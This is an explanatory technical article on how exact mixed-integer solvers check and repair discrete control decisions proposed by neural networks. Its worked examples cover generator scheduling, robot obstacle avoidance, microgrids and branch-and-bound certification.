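# How exact solvers check and repair control decisions proposed by neural networks

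## Background: discrete control decisions and why a network's choice is checked

A control system measures the state of a physical process and chooses actions that steer it. Some actions vary continuously, such as how much power a generator produces or how hard a motor pushes. Others are discrete: a generator is running or idle, a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, a mechanical finger touches an object or doesn't. Discrete choices make a control problem much harder to compute because each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. Engineers usually solve such problems with exact solvers, programs that search the combinations and can prove how good their answer is. Researchers have also trained neural networks to output a choice in a small fraction of the time, but without such a proof. The two methods can be combined, so that the network proposes a discrete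 decision, or a sequence of them, and a solver checks the proposal before it is executed.

### Generator scheduling as a mixed-integer program

Every day, grid operators decide which generators to run, a discrete problem called unit commitment. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) describes it with two sets of variables. A binary variable for each generator and hour equals 1 when the generator is online and 0 when it is not, and a continuous variable gives the power it produces. The schedule has to meet demand at the lowest cost while respecting limits on how fast a generator can change its output, how long it must stay on or off after a switch, and how much power the transmission lines can carry.

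Without the lines and the passage of time, the problem shrinks to something a reader can solve by hand. Suppose demand is 120 MW for one hour and three generators are available. Unit A produces 40–100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, plus $500 for each hour it is on. Unit B produces 20–50 MW at $30, plus $200. Unit C produces 10–30 MW at $50, plus $100. With u for a unit's on/off status and p for its output, the problem reads:

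```
minimise    20·pA + 500·uA + 30·pB + 200·uB + 50·pC + 100·uC
subject to  pA + pB + pC = 120
            40·uA ≤ pA ≤ 100·uA
            20·uB ≤ pB ≤  50·uB
            10·uC ≤ pC ≤  30·uC
            uA, uB, uC each 0 or 1
```

This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the rest are continuous. The output limits link the two kinds of variable. The third line forces A's output to zero when uA is 0 and keeps it between 40 and 100 MW when uA is 1. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) applies the same constraint to each of 51 generators in each of 72 hours.

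Three binary variables give eight on/off choices. A choice is feasible if some set of outputs satisfies every constraint.

| Units on | Possible total output (MW) | Cheapest way to meet 120 MW | Cost for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Infeasible | – |
| A | 40–100 | Infeasible | – |
| B | 20–50 | Infeasible | – |
| C | 10–30 | Infeasible | – |
| B, C | 30–80 | Infeasible | – |
| A, C | 50–130 | A 100, C 20 | $3,600 |
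| A, B | 60–150 | A 100, B 20 | $3,300 |
| A, B, C | 70–180 | A 90, B 20, C 10 | $3,700 |

The best choice is running A and B. Running C as well adds $100 for keeping it on and $300 because its minimum output displaces 10 MW of A's cheaper power.

Each row of the table was easy to fill in because, once the on/off choices are fixed, the load can be shared out by running the cheapest unit as hard as the limits allow. Fixing the on/off choices also simplifies problems well beyond this example. Cauligi, Culbertson and colleagues (2021), in *CoCo*, a method for robot control, call the binaries the "complicating" variables because fixing them leaves a single convex optimisation problem. Solvers handle such problems quickly, and any locally best answer is also the best overall. In the generator example the remaining problem is a linear program, the simplest type, so the difficulty lies in the number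 of rows.

### Writing "either/or" as arithmetic

Obstacle avoidance is a problem with binary variables, even though a robot's position and speed are continuous. The rule "stay out of this rectangle" is a disjunction, because the robot must be left of the rectangle, right of it, below it, or above it. Solvers accept lists of constraints that must all hold together, so the disjunction has to be translated into that form.

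The usual device is the big-M constraint. Take a robot in a workspace that runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and an obstacle that covers x from 4 to 6 and y from 2 to 5. Give each side of the obstacle a binary variable, d1 to d4, and choose a large number M, here 10:

```
x ≤ 4 + M·(1 − d1)      (left)
x ≥ 6 − M·(1 − d2)      (right)
y ≤ 2 + M·(1 − d3)      (below)
y ≥ 5 − M·(1 − d4)      (above)
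d1 + d2 + d3 + d4 ≥ 1
```

If d1 is 1, the first line becomes x ≤ 4, and the robot has to stay to the left. If d1 is 0, the line becomes x ≤ 14, which restricts nothing because it is true everywhere in the workspace. The last line requires the solver to switch on at least one of the four rules. Cauligi and colleagues set M for each rule to the largest amount by which any allowed position could break it. For the "left" rule that is 6, since x can reach 10. A smaller M would rule out acceptable positions. A much larger M is valid but slows the search, because the solver temporarily lets the binaries take fractional values, and with a huge M a small fraction is enough to stop the rules from excluding the obstacle.

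The same technique covers other rules that exclude a range of values. In *Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues (2025) steer a vehicle around an obstacle when its speed must be either zero or above some minimum. A generator that must be either off or producing at least 40 MW is subject to the same kind of rule.

### Planning again at every step

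Planning a single hour in isolation is artificial because each decision affects later ones. Generators have to stay on for a while once started, batteries carry energy forward, and a robot that swerves left constrains its motion for the next few seconds. Model predictive control (MPC) deals with this by planning over a finite horizon at every step, applying only the first action, and then planning again from a new measurement. If the plan contains discrete choices, every step requires solving a new mixed-integer program.

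*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control with Applications to Microgrids* (Oliveira da Silva, Dabiri and De Schutter, 2025) applies MPC to a microgrid, a small local network with its own generators and battery that can also trade electricity with the main grid. The controller replans every 30 minutes and looks up to 24 hours ahead. For each half-hour, it must decide whether to buy or sell electricity, whether to charge or discharge the battery, and which generators to run.

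The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of time steps. Each obstacle needs four variables at every step, so one case that Cauligi and colleagues tested, with 11 steps and eight obstacles, has 352. The schedule that Pramita and O'Sullivan study has 51 × 72 = 3,672 on/off statuses, and the number of combinations has about 1,100 digits. Branch-and-bound, the standard exact search, avoids trying them all by discarding whole groups of combinations once it can prove that none of them improves on the best solution found so far. Still, unit commitment is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

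### How long an exact answer takes

Pramita and O'Sullivan gave an open-source solver one processor core and 100 seconds for each of 100 test schedules on a mid-sized grid. The median solve took 52 seconds, and the solver proved 77 of the schedules optimal to within its 0.1% tolerance. Their trained network produced a schedule in about 0.07 seconds, but 52 seconds is a modest wait for a plan that covers three days. The case for a faster method therefore depends on larger systems, frequent re-solving, or machines that move.

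Larger systems can be hard to solve in the time available. Vyas, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization models and algorithms for the Unit Commitment problem*, estimate that an operator preparing the next day's schedule can spare only 10 to 15 minutes for the solve, because checking data and analysing the network take up most of the time. On a test system with 1,181 generators, a commercial solver usually reached a one-hour limit. It stopped with a median optimality gap of nearly 5%, which is the relative difference between the cost of the best schedule found and a proven lower bound on the cost of any schedule. Slides published by FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, show that MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, then set limits of 1,200 seconds and a 0.1% gap for its day-ahead market. A small percentage of cases ended with large gaps. Slow solves are still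 a problem, and RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026) describes day-ahead models that took longer to solve during a winter emergency.

Robots have far less time. Cauligi and colleagues cite control rates of 10 to 100 decisions a second, which leaves 10 to 100 milliseconds per decision. They tested a cart that balances a pole between two soft walls, a problem with only 40 binary variables. They turned off some of the features that speed up a commercial solver, to imitate a small onboard processor, and stopped it after 50 milliseconds. By then it had found a feasible plan for 91% of the test problems, but only 44% of those plans were optimal.

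Average times also make the solver look more suitable for control than it is, because a controller needs every answer before the next step begins. In the microgrid experiments with the shortest horizon, the slowest exact solve took nearly six times as long as the average one. The time needed to evaluate a network and then solve a linear program is much more predictable, which Oliveira da Silva and colleagues count as an advantage in itself.

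### Why a network's answer carries no guarantee

Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, trained a network on the same 51-generator system. It predicted about 98% of the individual on/off statuses correctly, but only 31.6% of its raw schedules were feasible.

An error rate of 2% means that about 73 of the 3,672 statuses in a typical schedule are wrong, and one error can be enough to break a rule. A schedule with 98.7% of its statuses right still failed because it broke the rules on how long generators must stay on or off.

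Pourahmadi and colleagues point to a deeper reason. Optimal decisions tend to lie at the edge of what the constraints allow, because spare capacity costs money, so a small error can violate them. In the three-generator example, the best choice is to run A and B. Without A, the system can supply only 50 MW, and without B only 100 MW, so neither schedule is feasible. The third possible mistake, turning on C as well, leaves a feasible schedule that costs $400 more. When a network is trained to copy optimal schedules, its training penalises each wrong status by its distance from the right one, and the examples contain no information about whether the alternatives would have worked or what they would have cost. Pourahmadi and colleagues add that the failures can become systematic when conditions drift away from the training data.

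Better training lowers the failure rate. With a horizon of 48 half-hours, a network that Oliveira da Silva and colleagues trained to imitate optimal decisions made about 94 infeasible proposals per 1,000. Another network, which learned by trial and error in simulation and was penalized for each infeasible attempt, made 11 per 1,000. At that lower rate, a controller that acts 48 times a day would still make an infeasible proposal about every two days. Zamponi and colleagues conclude more generally that learned predictors of this kind often lack a formal guarantee and need a fallback for when their output is invalid.

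### Feasible, optimal and safe

A checker can establish whether a proposed decision is feasible, optimal or safe, and people often confuse these properties. A decision is feasible if it satisfies every constraint in the checker's model. It is optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible decision has a lower objective value in that model. It is safe if it never leads the real system to a forbidden state.

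Running A and C is feasible but not optimal, since A and B would save $300. The same distinction arises in real markets on a finer scale. Mereness's *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* (2025) describes a system at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, that has solved a mixed-integer program every five minutes since 5 December 2025 to recompute the dispatch of power and reserves. ERCOT's *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026) reports that the operator soon noticed intervals in which some generators and batteries did not receive their most profitable assignment, although no constraint specific to them prevented it. ERCOT traced the problem to solver settings and possibly to the solver's algorithm, and changed both in January 2026. It reduced the gap at which the solver may stop searching from one part in ten thousand to one part in ten million. The old gap amounts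 to 33 cents on a $3,300 bill and more on the bill for Texas.

No solver setting can guarantee safety, however, because the obstacle constraints above apply only at the time steps and not between them. Suppose a robot is at (3.8, 4.2), to the left of the rectangle, at one step and at (5, 5.2), above it, at the next. Both positions satisfy the constraints, but the straight line between them cuts through the rectangle's corner.

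A blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, found that a generator declared unavailable the night before was not replaced, and that the day's schedule had fewer voltage-controlling units than any other day in 2025. EPRI also notes that simulations made in advance are only as useful as their models are accurate. The three-generator program does not model voltage, so it would accept such a schedule. The schedule alone does not explain the blackout, however. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, a 49-member panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting.

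The mismatch can also be harmless. If the model required 15 MW of spare capacity, it would reject A and C, which have only 10 MW to spare, even though on most days using either one would cause no problems.

### From measurement to action

At each step of the control loop, the controller measures the state of the system, and the network uses the measurement to propose values for the binary variables. The solver fixes the variables at those values and looks for continuous values that satisfy the constraints. If it finds them, the controller can accept the proposal and act on it. If none exist, the proposal must be repaired, meaning replaced with a feasible decision, usually one that is close to the proposal or has a low objective value.

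Le and Mangharam (2026), in *Learning to Solve Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming with Neural Networks*, use a variant of this loop for a robot that pushes a box. Their network offers several candidates for the discrete part at once, in case its first guess is wrong, and an optimiser then refines the continuous motion for each. Oliveira da Silva and colleagues suggest other ways out of a failed check: take the network's second choice, fall back on a simple rule such as producing as much as possible locally and trading the difference, or solve the full mixed-integer program if there is time. (A shield, another kind of runtime check, tests actions against a safety rule and usually ignores their cost.)

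In the three-generator example, suppose the network proposes B and C. The solver sets uA to 0, finds that the other two can reach only 80 MW, and rejects the proposal. Given the model, this result is certain, and the check takes almost no time. Suppose instead the network proposes A and C. The solver finds outputs of 100 and 20 MW and a cost of $3,600, so the proposal passes. A and B would have cost about 8% less, but to find that out, the solver has to consider choices that the network did not propose.

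## How neural networks propose discrete control decisions

The solver checks every proposal in the same way, but some networks' proposals fail far more often than others, and some networks propose decisions that pass but are suboptimal. Much of the difference comes from training. In all the methods below, the network receives similar input, consisting of whatever changes from one problem to the next, such as the measured state, the goal, the obstacle positions or a price forecast, while the model's equations stay the same. The methods differ in the feedback the network gets on its answers.

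### Copying a solver's answers

The most direct method is supervised learning, or imitation. An engineer samples thousands of situations that the controller might meet, solves each one to optimality with branch-and-bound, and stores it with the optimal binary values. Training then adjusts the network until its outputs match the stored values as closely as possible. In operation, the controller rounds the outputs to 0 or 1 and solves only the continuous problem that remains, which is quick. The slow combinatorial search happens before deployment, when there is no real-time deadline.

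Le, Xie and Mangharam (2025), in *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming*, trained such a network for a robot that has to get past three obstacles. The network takes six numbers describing the robot's position, velocity and goal, and produces 240 binary values, four for each obstacle at each of 20 time steps. Evaluating the network and solving the remaining continuous problem took 7.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for a commercial solver on the full problem. But 71.7% of the resulting plans violated a constraint.

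As with the generator schedules, small error rates add up. If a network predicts each binary variable with 99.5% accuracy and its errors are independent, it would get all 240 right in only 30% of problems, although many errors are harmless. Another, less obvious cause lies in the stored answers.

### When several answers are right

Take the obstacle from the earlier example, which covers x from 4 to 6 and y from 2 to 5, and suppose that the best plan puts the robot at (3, 6), diagonally off the upper left corner. The robot is then both left of the obstacle and above it. The binaries for "right" and "below" have to be 0, because the robot's position breaks those rules. The other two can take any values as long as at least one of them is 1:

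| d1 (left) | d2 (right) | d3 (below) | d4 (above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same motion with the same objective value, and a solver returns whichever it happens to reach. Two nearly identical training problems can therefore have different labels. If half of the labels in some region are the first row and half are the second, a network reduces its average error by giving d1 and d4 values near 0.5. Rounding can turn both into 0, which leaves none of the four rules switched on and violates the program's constraints.

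Cauligi and colleagues designed CoCo, short for "Combinatorial Offline, Convex Online", around this problem. CoCo's network picks an entry from a dictionary of what they call logical strategies, rather than predicting the binaries one by one. To build the dictionary, a program solves each training problem and lists the rules that the optimal motion breaks, here "right" and "below". A logical strategy consists of that list and any one valid setting of the binaries, so the three rows of the table become a single entry. Each new strategy gets a number, and the network learns to predict the number from the situation.

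In operation, the network scores every entry in the dictionary. The solver takes the highest-scoring entry, enforces the rules not on that entry's list, and looks for a feasible motion. If it finds none, it tries the next entry. Every entry comes from a problem that a solver has already solved, so CoCo can't propose an assignment that switches on none of the rules for an obstacle. However, it also can't propose a strategy that did not appear in training.

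Cauligi and colleagues tested CoCo in 2021 on the cart-pole problem, where 40 binary variables encode when the pole touches a wall. They trained a very small network, with three layers of 32 neurons, on 90,000 solved problems and tested it on 10,000 more. CoCo found a feasible plan for 99% of the test problems. The success rate was 82% for a network of the same design that predicted the binary variables directly, and 69% for a method that copies the answers of the most similar stored problems. The commercial solver Mosek found a feasible plan for 91% within the 50-millisecond limit.

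CoCo could try up to ten candidates per problem, but this explains little of its lead over the direct predictor. In 98% of the cases where CoCo found a feasible plan, the first candidate was optimal, so at least 97% of all the problems needed only one attempt. The extra attempts can account for about two of the 17 percentage points between the two methods. The Mosek figure dates from 2021 and is a poor guide to today's solvers.

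### Keeping the dictionary small

A dictionary of strategies can grow almost as fast as the number of training problems. For a free-flying space robot among obstacles, a strategy for the whole scene has to cover every obstacle at every time step. An earlier method that used such strategies collected about 67,000 of them from 90,000 training problems. That left about 1.3 examples per strategy, which is hardly enough to learn from, and the method found feasible plans for 8% of the test problems.

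CoCo splits the strategy by obstacle, which works because each binary variable shares its logical constraints only with the other binary variables for the same obstacle. The network receives an image of the whole scene with one obstacle in a different colour, and predicts how the robot should pass that obstacle. Splitting the strategy shrinks the dictionary to 458 entries and raises the share of problems with a feasible plan to 92%, and 90% of those plans were optimal. Mosek found feasible plans for slightly more problems but took twice as long.

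The network's choices for each obstacle must then be combined. Although the network receives the whole scene as input each time, its choices for different obstacles may be incompatible. Trying every combination is impractical, since ten options for each of eight obstacles make 100 million combinations. Cauligi and colleagues test a random sample of combinations and always include the one made of the network's top choice for every obstacle.

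A third experiment shows that feasibility can depend more on the task than on the network. A robot hand had to choose four contact points out of 30 on an object. Any four points give a feasible grasp, so the experiment tested only how good the grasp was. CoCo found the best grasp in 99% of cases, while the solver, cut off at 50 milliseconds, usually returned a poor one.

### Learning from failed attempts

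Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples. The network tries decisions in a simulator and receives rewards based on the results. Oliveira da Silva and colleagues include both the microgrid and the continuous optimiser in the simulator. At each step, the network receives the battery's charge and forecasts of prices, demand and renewable generation, and proposes all the on/off choices for the horizon. The simulator holds these choices fixed and solves the resulting linear program. If the program is feasible, the simulator applies the first action and computes a reward from the cost. If it is infeasible, the reward is negative, for example −1, and the episode ends.

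The usual way to learn from such rewards is to estimate a value function, or Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. A standard network for this has one output for each possible action. The microgrid has five yes-or-no choices every half-hour, three of them about generators, so there are 32 possible combinations. Over 48 half-hours there are more than 10^72 possible sequences, too many for any network to have an output for each.

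Oliveira da Silva and colleagues therefore define a separate value function for each step of the horizon. Each one compares only the 32 combinations for its own half-hour, on the assumption that the current policy makes all the other choices. That leaves 48 × 32 = 1,536 values to estimate. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order and carries a memory forward, computes them from the first half-hour to the last:

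```
value of choice c at step l  ≈  Q_l(state and forecasts, c, memory of steps before l)
proposal at step l           =  the c with the highest value
```

The memory lets a choice for the evening depend on a choice for noon, but not the reverse. This design is based on the assumption that earlier choices matter more to a decision than later ones. For a battery this is debatable, because whether to discharge at noon depends on the plan for the evening, although the network can infer some of that plan from the forecasts. When a sequence is infeasible, all 48 functions receive the same negative target, even if a single half-hour caused the problem, so it takes many attempts to identify which choice was responsible.

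For comparison, a recurrent network of the same type was trained to imitate optimal solutions. Both networks were trained on Dutch demand and renewable generation data from 2022, scaled down to the size of a microgrid, and tested on data from 2021. Prices were drawn at random because real ones were not public. Each test covered 3,000 random starting states.

| Horizon (half-hours) | Infeasible per 1,000, reinforcement | Infeasible per 1,000, supervised | Optimality gap, reinforcement | Optimality gap, supervised |
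|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 24.6 | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 2.3 | 12.3 | 0.36% | 0.12% |
| 24 | 1.0 | 54.3 | 0.59% | 0.15% |
| 48 | 11.0 | 93.67 | 0.76% | 0.18% |

At the longest horizon, the rates correspond to 33 infeasible proposals for reinforcement learning and 281 for supervised learning. Chance does not explain the difference between the two methods. The reinforcement learner failed between three and seven times at each of the three shorter horizons, so the differences among those rates may well be due to chance.

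The supervised network's proposals cost less when they passed. On a $1,000 bill, the gaps at the longest horizon amount to $1.80 for the supervised network and $7.60 for the other. An infeasible linear program has no cost, so these gaps can cover only the proposals that passed, and the supervised network's figure excludes the 9% of cases in which it failed.

The trade-off makes sense given how each network was trained. The supervised network trained only on optimal schedules, which tend to sit at the limits of the constraints, so its proposals are usually very cheap but sometimes slightly infeasible. The reinforcement learner violated the constraints many times during training and was penalised for it. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an infeasible attempt earns −1, an infeasible schedule loses far more reward than a slightly more expensive one, so training favours decisions that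 leave some margin. The reinforcement learner also had no optimal schedules to copy and had to find cheap ones by trial and error. Oliveira da Silva and colleagues say further work is needed to show whether the pattern holds for other problems.

Both networks were trained on the same microgrid model that the controller used for planning and the tests used to simulate the grid. This makes the comparison between the networks fair, but all the rates in the table were measured with an exact model of the grid and exact forecasts.

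### Putting the constraints into the training score

Self-supervised training removes both the solved examples and the trial and error. It scores the network's output with the optimisation problem's own formulas, adding a penalty for each constraint that the output breaks:

```
loss = cost of the plan + λ · (total amount of constraint violation)
```

In the three-generator example, the weight λ determines whether training favours a schedule that meets demand. The best feasible choice, A and B, costs $3,300. Running A alone at full power costs $2,500 but leaves demand 20 MW short. With λ at $30 per missing megawatt, A alone scores 2,500 + 600 = 3,100, which is better than the best feasible choice, so training would push the network towards a schedule that doesn't meet demand. With λ at $50, A alone scores 3,500, which is worse. The break-even point is $40 per missing megawatt. Nobody knows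 this value in advance for a large problem, and if λ is set very high, differences in cost have little effect on training.

The rounding step also interferes with training, which relies on computing how the loss changes when each weight in the network changes slightly. A slight change almost never flips a rounded output, so the computed slope is zero and the network learns nothing. The common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the rounded value to compute the loss but computes the slope as if the rounding were a smooth curve.

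Le and colleagues added a solver to the training loop. The network proposes values for the binary variables, and a quadratic program finds the best continuous values for them. The program would normally have no solution when the binary values are infeasible, so the network would get no feedback on the proposals where feedback matters most. They therefore let the program violate constraints in exchange for a penalty. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, the program gives the true optimum for those binary values whenever one exists, and otherwise the plan with the least total violation.

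With this arrangement and no solved examples, the violation rate on the robot problem fell from 71.7% to 0.6%, but the plans had worse objective values than those of the imitating network. A hybrid that adds an imitation term to the loss was between the two on both measures, with violations in 8% of problems.

In the microgrid, penalties led to feasible decisions and imitation to low cost, but the second test problem in the same work doesn't follow this pattern. It concerns two heat storage tanks and a heater that has four power levels and may move only one level at a time. The self-supervised network always respected this rule but did poorly on the constraints that involve continuous quantities. The imitating network violated those constraints in 4.8% of problems and the hybrid in 5.6%. The hybrid broke the rule about levels less often, at 1.1% against 5.7% for the imitating network. Le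 and colleagues also had to tune the weights in the loss by hand. The ranking of the methods seems to depend on the problem, so a designer would have to measure it each time.

### Running without a solver

In the methods described so far, the network outputs the discrete decisions and an optimiser computes the rest. In *Learning to Solve Parametric Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems via Differentiable Predictive Control*, Boldocký, Dadras Javan and colleagues (2025) use a network that outputs both the integer and the continuous decisions. In operation, the controller only evaluates this network and needs no optimiser.

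During training, the network outputs an action and the model computes the next state, repeating until the end of the horizon. The program adds up the costs and penalties along the way. Every step is differentiable once a smooth approximation replaces the rounding, so the program can compute how the total changes with each weight in the network and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The researchers tested the method on a similar system of heat tanks, with two heat pumps and up to three heating rods. With a horizon of 30 steps, the network's decisions gave an objective value between 0.6% and 0.7% higher than the optimum, depending on how it handled the rounding. The network took a millisecond or less per decision, while a commercial solver averaged 3.9 seconds and exceeded a 30-second limit on 3.6% of the problems. With a shorter horizon of ten steps, the gap from the optimum was between 11%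 and 17%, which the researchers attributed to training on sequences too short to show how the system responds.

Boldocký, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) later tried the approach on a harder system in *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control*. They simulated a cooling plant in which the controller decides which chillers run, how cold they are and how fast the water flows. Without correction, the network's on/off outputs clustered around the rounding threshold of 0.5, where a small disturbance can switch a chiller on or off. They therefore added a penalty on δ(1 − δ), where δ is the output before rounding. This term is zero when δ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the penalty pushes the output away from the threshold.

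In a simulated week, a cooling system with three chillers used 15.57 MWh under the network's control, 11.2% less than under a conventional controller based on fixed thresholds. The network also matched the servers' cooling needs less closely, with an average deviation of 9.3% compared with 5.9%, so some of the saving may come from this poorer match. An exact solver was not a practical alternative because it usually reached its time limit of 180 seconds, the whole interval between decisions.

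The controller in the chiller study satisfies two kinds of constraints without checking them. One chiller is always on, which meets the rule that at least one must run, and the controller clips the network's outputs to the allowed range, which enforces the limits on flow and temperature settings. Neither method works for the resulting water temperatures, because they depend on the dynamics of the plant. Only the penalty used in training discourages violations of the limits on those temperatures, and Boldocký and colleagues state that it does not guarantee the limits are met.

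Without a solver, the controller also lacks a step that would detect a bad proposal. A designer can restore this check with little computation by running the proposed plan through the model and testing every constraint. But a failed test shows only that this combination of discrete and continuous values breaks a constraint. The same discrete choices might have worked with other continuous values, a possibility that an infeasible linear program would rule out.

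### Offering several candidates

Most of these networks score every option before they pick one, so producing a second or third candidate takes almost no extra computation. Testing a candidate takes much more. CoCo stops at the first feasible candidate. Le and Mangharam instead refine a fixed number of candidates (two, four or eight) and then choose among the results by feasibility and objective value.

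Their box-pushing robot is a harder case than the ones above. At each time step, it either touches one of the four faces of the box or moves freely in one of four regions around it. The problem is still nonconvex once those choices are fixed, because the torque on the box depends on the force multiplied by the contact position. The refinement therefore approximates the problem near the current plan with a quadratic program, solves it, moves the plan part of the way towards the solution, and repeats this up to three times. The network supplies a starting motion for each set of discrete choices.

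Solved examples took so much computation that Le and Mangharam had only 300 for training. In 100 test scenarios, eight candidates with three rounds of refinement reduced the worst constraint violation to about a tenth of what the network alone produced. The time grew in proportion to the number of candidates, from 0.23 seconds for two to 0.92 for eight, and hardly varied between problems. A commercial solver averaged 395 seconds and hit its 400-second limit on most problems. The reference solutions are therefore usually the best it had found by then, so the networks' true optimality gaps may be larger than reported.

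Each quadratic program penalizes constraint violations but allows them, so the refinement always returns a plan, even when no feasible one exists. Reducing a violation to a tenth of its size still leaves the plan infeasible. If all eight plans fail, the discrete choices may still be feasible, because three rounds of approximation may have been too few or may have led to a poor local solution. The infeasible linear program in the three-generator example proved that the discrete choices were infeasible, but a failed refinement of a nonconvex problem does not prove this.

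### What the error rates say about safety

If a controller checks every proposal with an exact method before acting, the network's error rate has little direct effect on safety. Infeasible proposals never reach the machine, whether there are 94 of them per 1,000 or 11. The lower rate still helps because each rejection takes time to handle, through a repair or in the worst case a full solve, and often running out of time is a separate safety problem.

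Without a check, even a low failure rate can cause frequent failures. CoCo failed on 1% of the cart-pole test problems. If problems in operation resembled these, a controller making 10 to 100 decisions a second would fail about once every one to ten seconds. CoCo at least detects its failures, because the solver reports when it finds no plan.

A network that makes no infeasible decisions in testing may still make them in use. Boldocký and colleagues simulated each version of their solver-free network from 20 starting points, for 1,872 steps each, and none of its 37,440 decisions was infeasible. If those decisions were independent, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 12,500. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes 12,500 decisions in 43 days, so it could still fail about every six weeks. The decisions were not independent,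 because each step starts from a state much like the one before, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies.

An average success rate can also hide where the failures are. When Cauligi and colleagues tested networks trained on scenes with eight obstacles on scenes with six to 12, the share of problems solved fell roughly linearly as obstacles were added. A test set made up mostly of sparse scenes would have given an average that overstated how often the networks succeeded in crowded ones.

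Under certain conditions, statistics can turn test results into a proper bound. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) does this for cost, using conformal prediction. The method uses one set of solved problems to train a predictor of how far a learned solution is from the optimum. It then measures how often and by how much the predictor underestimates this gap on a second set, which was not used in training, and widens the bound accordingly. The resulting bound has the form "with 95% probability, this solution is within so many percent of the optimum". The tests covered facility location, knapsack and vehicle routing problems, all of which are solved only once.

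Such a bound holds if new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. Control can violate this condition because each decision affects the next state, and therefore the next problem. A network that runs its battery slightly too low will keep facing low-battery problems, which may have been rare in a random sample. In the microgrid and heat-tank studies, the same model was used to generate the training problems and grade the answers. A low error rate there is good evidence that the network has learned the model's constraints, but it does not show whether the network handles hazards the model omits, however many problems are sampled.

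## What branch-and-bound can certify about a proposal

To prove that a proposal is optimal, a solver must show that no alternative is better. Branch-and-bound rules out alternatives in groups, and the three-generator example is small enough to follow the whole search.

### The search on three generators

Branch-and-bound begins by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, so a generator can be 40% on and incur 40% of its hourly charge. This relaxation is a linear program here, which is easier to solve than the original problem. Every schedule that satisfies the original constraints also satisfies the relaxed ones, so the relaxation's optimal cost can't be higher than the cost of the best real schedule.

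In the relaxation, unit A at full output costs $25 per megawatt-hour, which is $20 plus its $500 charge spread over 100 MW. The same calculation gives $34 for B and $53.33 for C. The cheapest way to meet 120 MW is therefore to take 100 MW from A and 20 MW from B, with uB at 0.4. This schedule is infeasible, but its cost of $3,180 is a lower bound on the cost of any feasible schedule.

The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, here uB, and splits the problem into two cases:

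| Subproblem | Cheapest relaxed schedule | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Root (nothing fixed) | A on, B at 0.4, C off | $3,180 |
| B off | A on, C at 0.67 | $3,566.67 |
| B on | A on, C off | $3,300 |

With B on, the relaxation gives all three binaries integer values, so its schedule is feasible for the original problem and becomes the incumbent. Its cost of $3,300 is the lowest possible with B on, so the solver doesn't need to search that case further. Any schedule with B off costs at least $3,566.67, so the solver discards those four choices without examining them individually. This settles all eight choices after three linear programs.

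Larger searches repeat the same step many times. In *Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems*, Marcucci and Tedrake (2019) describe a version in which the solver discards a case as soon as that case cannot beat the incumbent by more than a set tolerance. The answer is then optimal only to within that tolerance, which is usually what "optimal" means in a solver's output.

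### What the proposal adds to the search

A network's proposal can serve as the first incumbent. If the network proposes A and B, at $3,300, the solver can discard "B off" as soon as it computes that case's lower bound of $3,566.67. If the network proposes A and C, at $3,600, the solver can't discard "B off" yet, because the bound doesn't rule out a cheaper solution there. A solver that explores "B off" first then has to split it on C. Without C the case is infeasible, and with C it costs $3,600, so the split finds nothing cheaper. The solver has to solve two more linear programs because of the poor proposal, but the final answer is still A and B.

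A good incumbent also reduces the work on individual relaxations. *Exact and Heuristic Methods with Warm-start for Embedded Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (Naik and Bemporad, 2021) presents a branch-and-bound solver for small onboard processors. The solver approaches each relaxation's bound from below, so it can stop once the running value passes the incumbent's cost. On "B off", it could stop at $3,300 instead of continuing to $3,566.67. It also accepts suggested values for the binaries, either from the previous control step or from a neural network.

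The savings are limited, though. Even if the solver has A and B from the start, it still solves the same three linear programs. Even a network that always proposed an optimal solution would leave the solver to prove optimality, which Marcucci and Tedrake note is in principle as hard as solving the problem from scratch and is generally the larger part of the work.

### Feasible, within a gap, or optimal

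How much work a check takes therefore depends on the verdict the controller needs.

Feasibility takes the least computation to certify, since it requires solving only one continuous problem, but a feasible answer can be far from the best one. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a test of three quick heuristics from the open-source solver SCIP. On one family of problems, all three found a feasible solution every time, but the solutions were on average 76% to 95% away from the optimum.

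To show that a proposal is within a stated gap, the solver also needs a lower bound, which the root relaxation already provides. A and C cost $3,600 against a bound of $3,180, so they are at most 13.2% more expensive than the best schedule. For A and B the same bound gives a gap of 3.8%, although they are optimal. A proven gap is an upper limit on the error, and some or all of it may come from a weak bound.

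To certify that the proposal is optimal, the solver must raise the lower bound until it reaches the proposal's cost. In this example, that requires the split on B.

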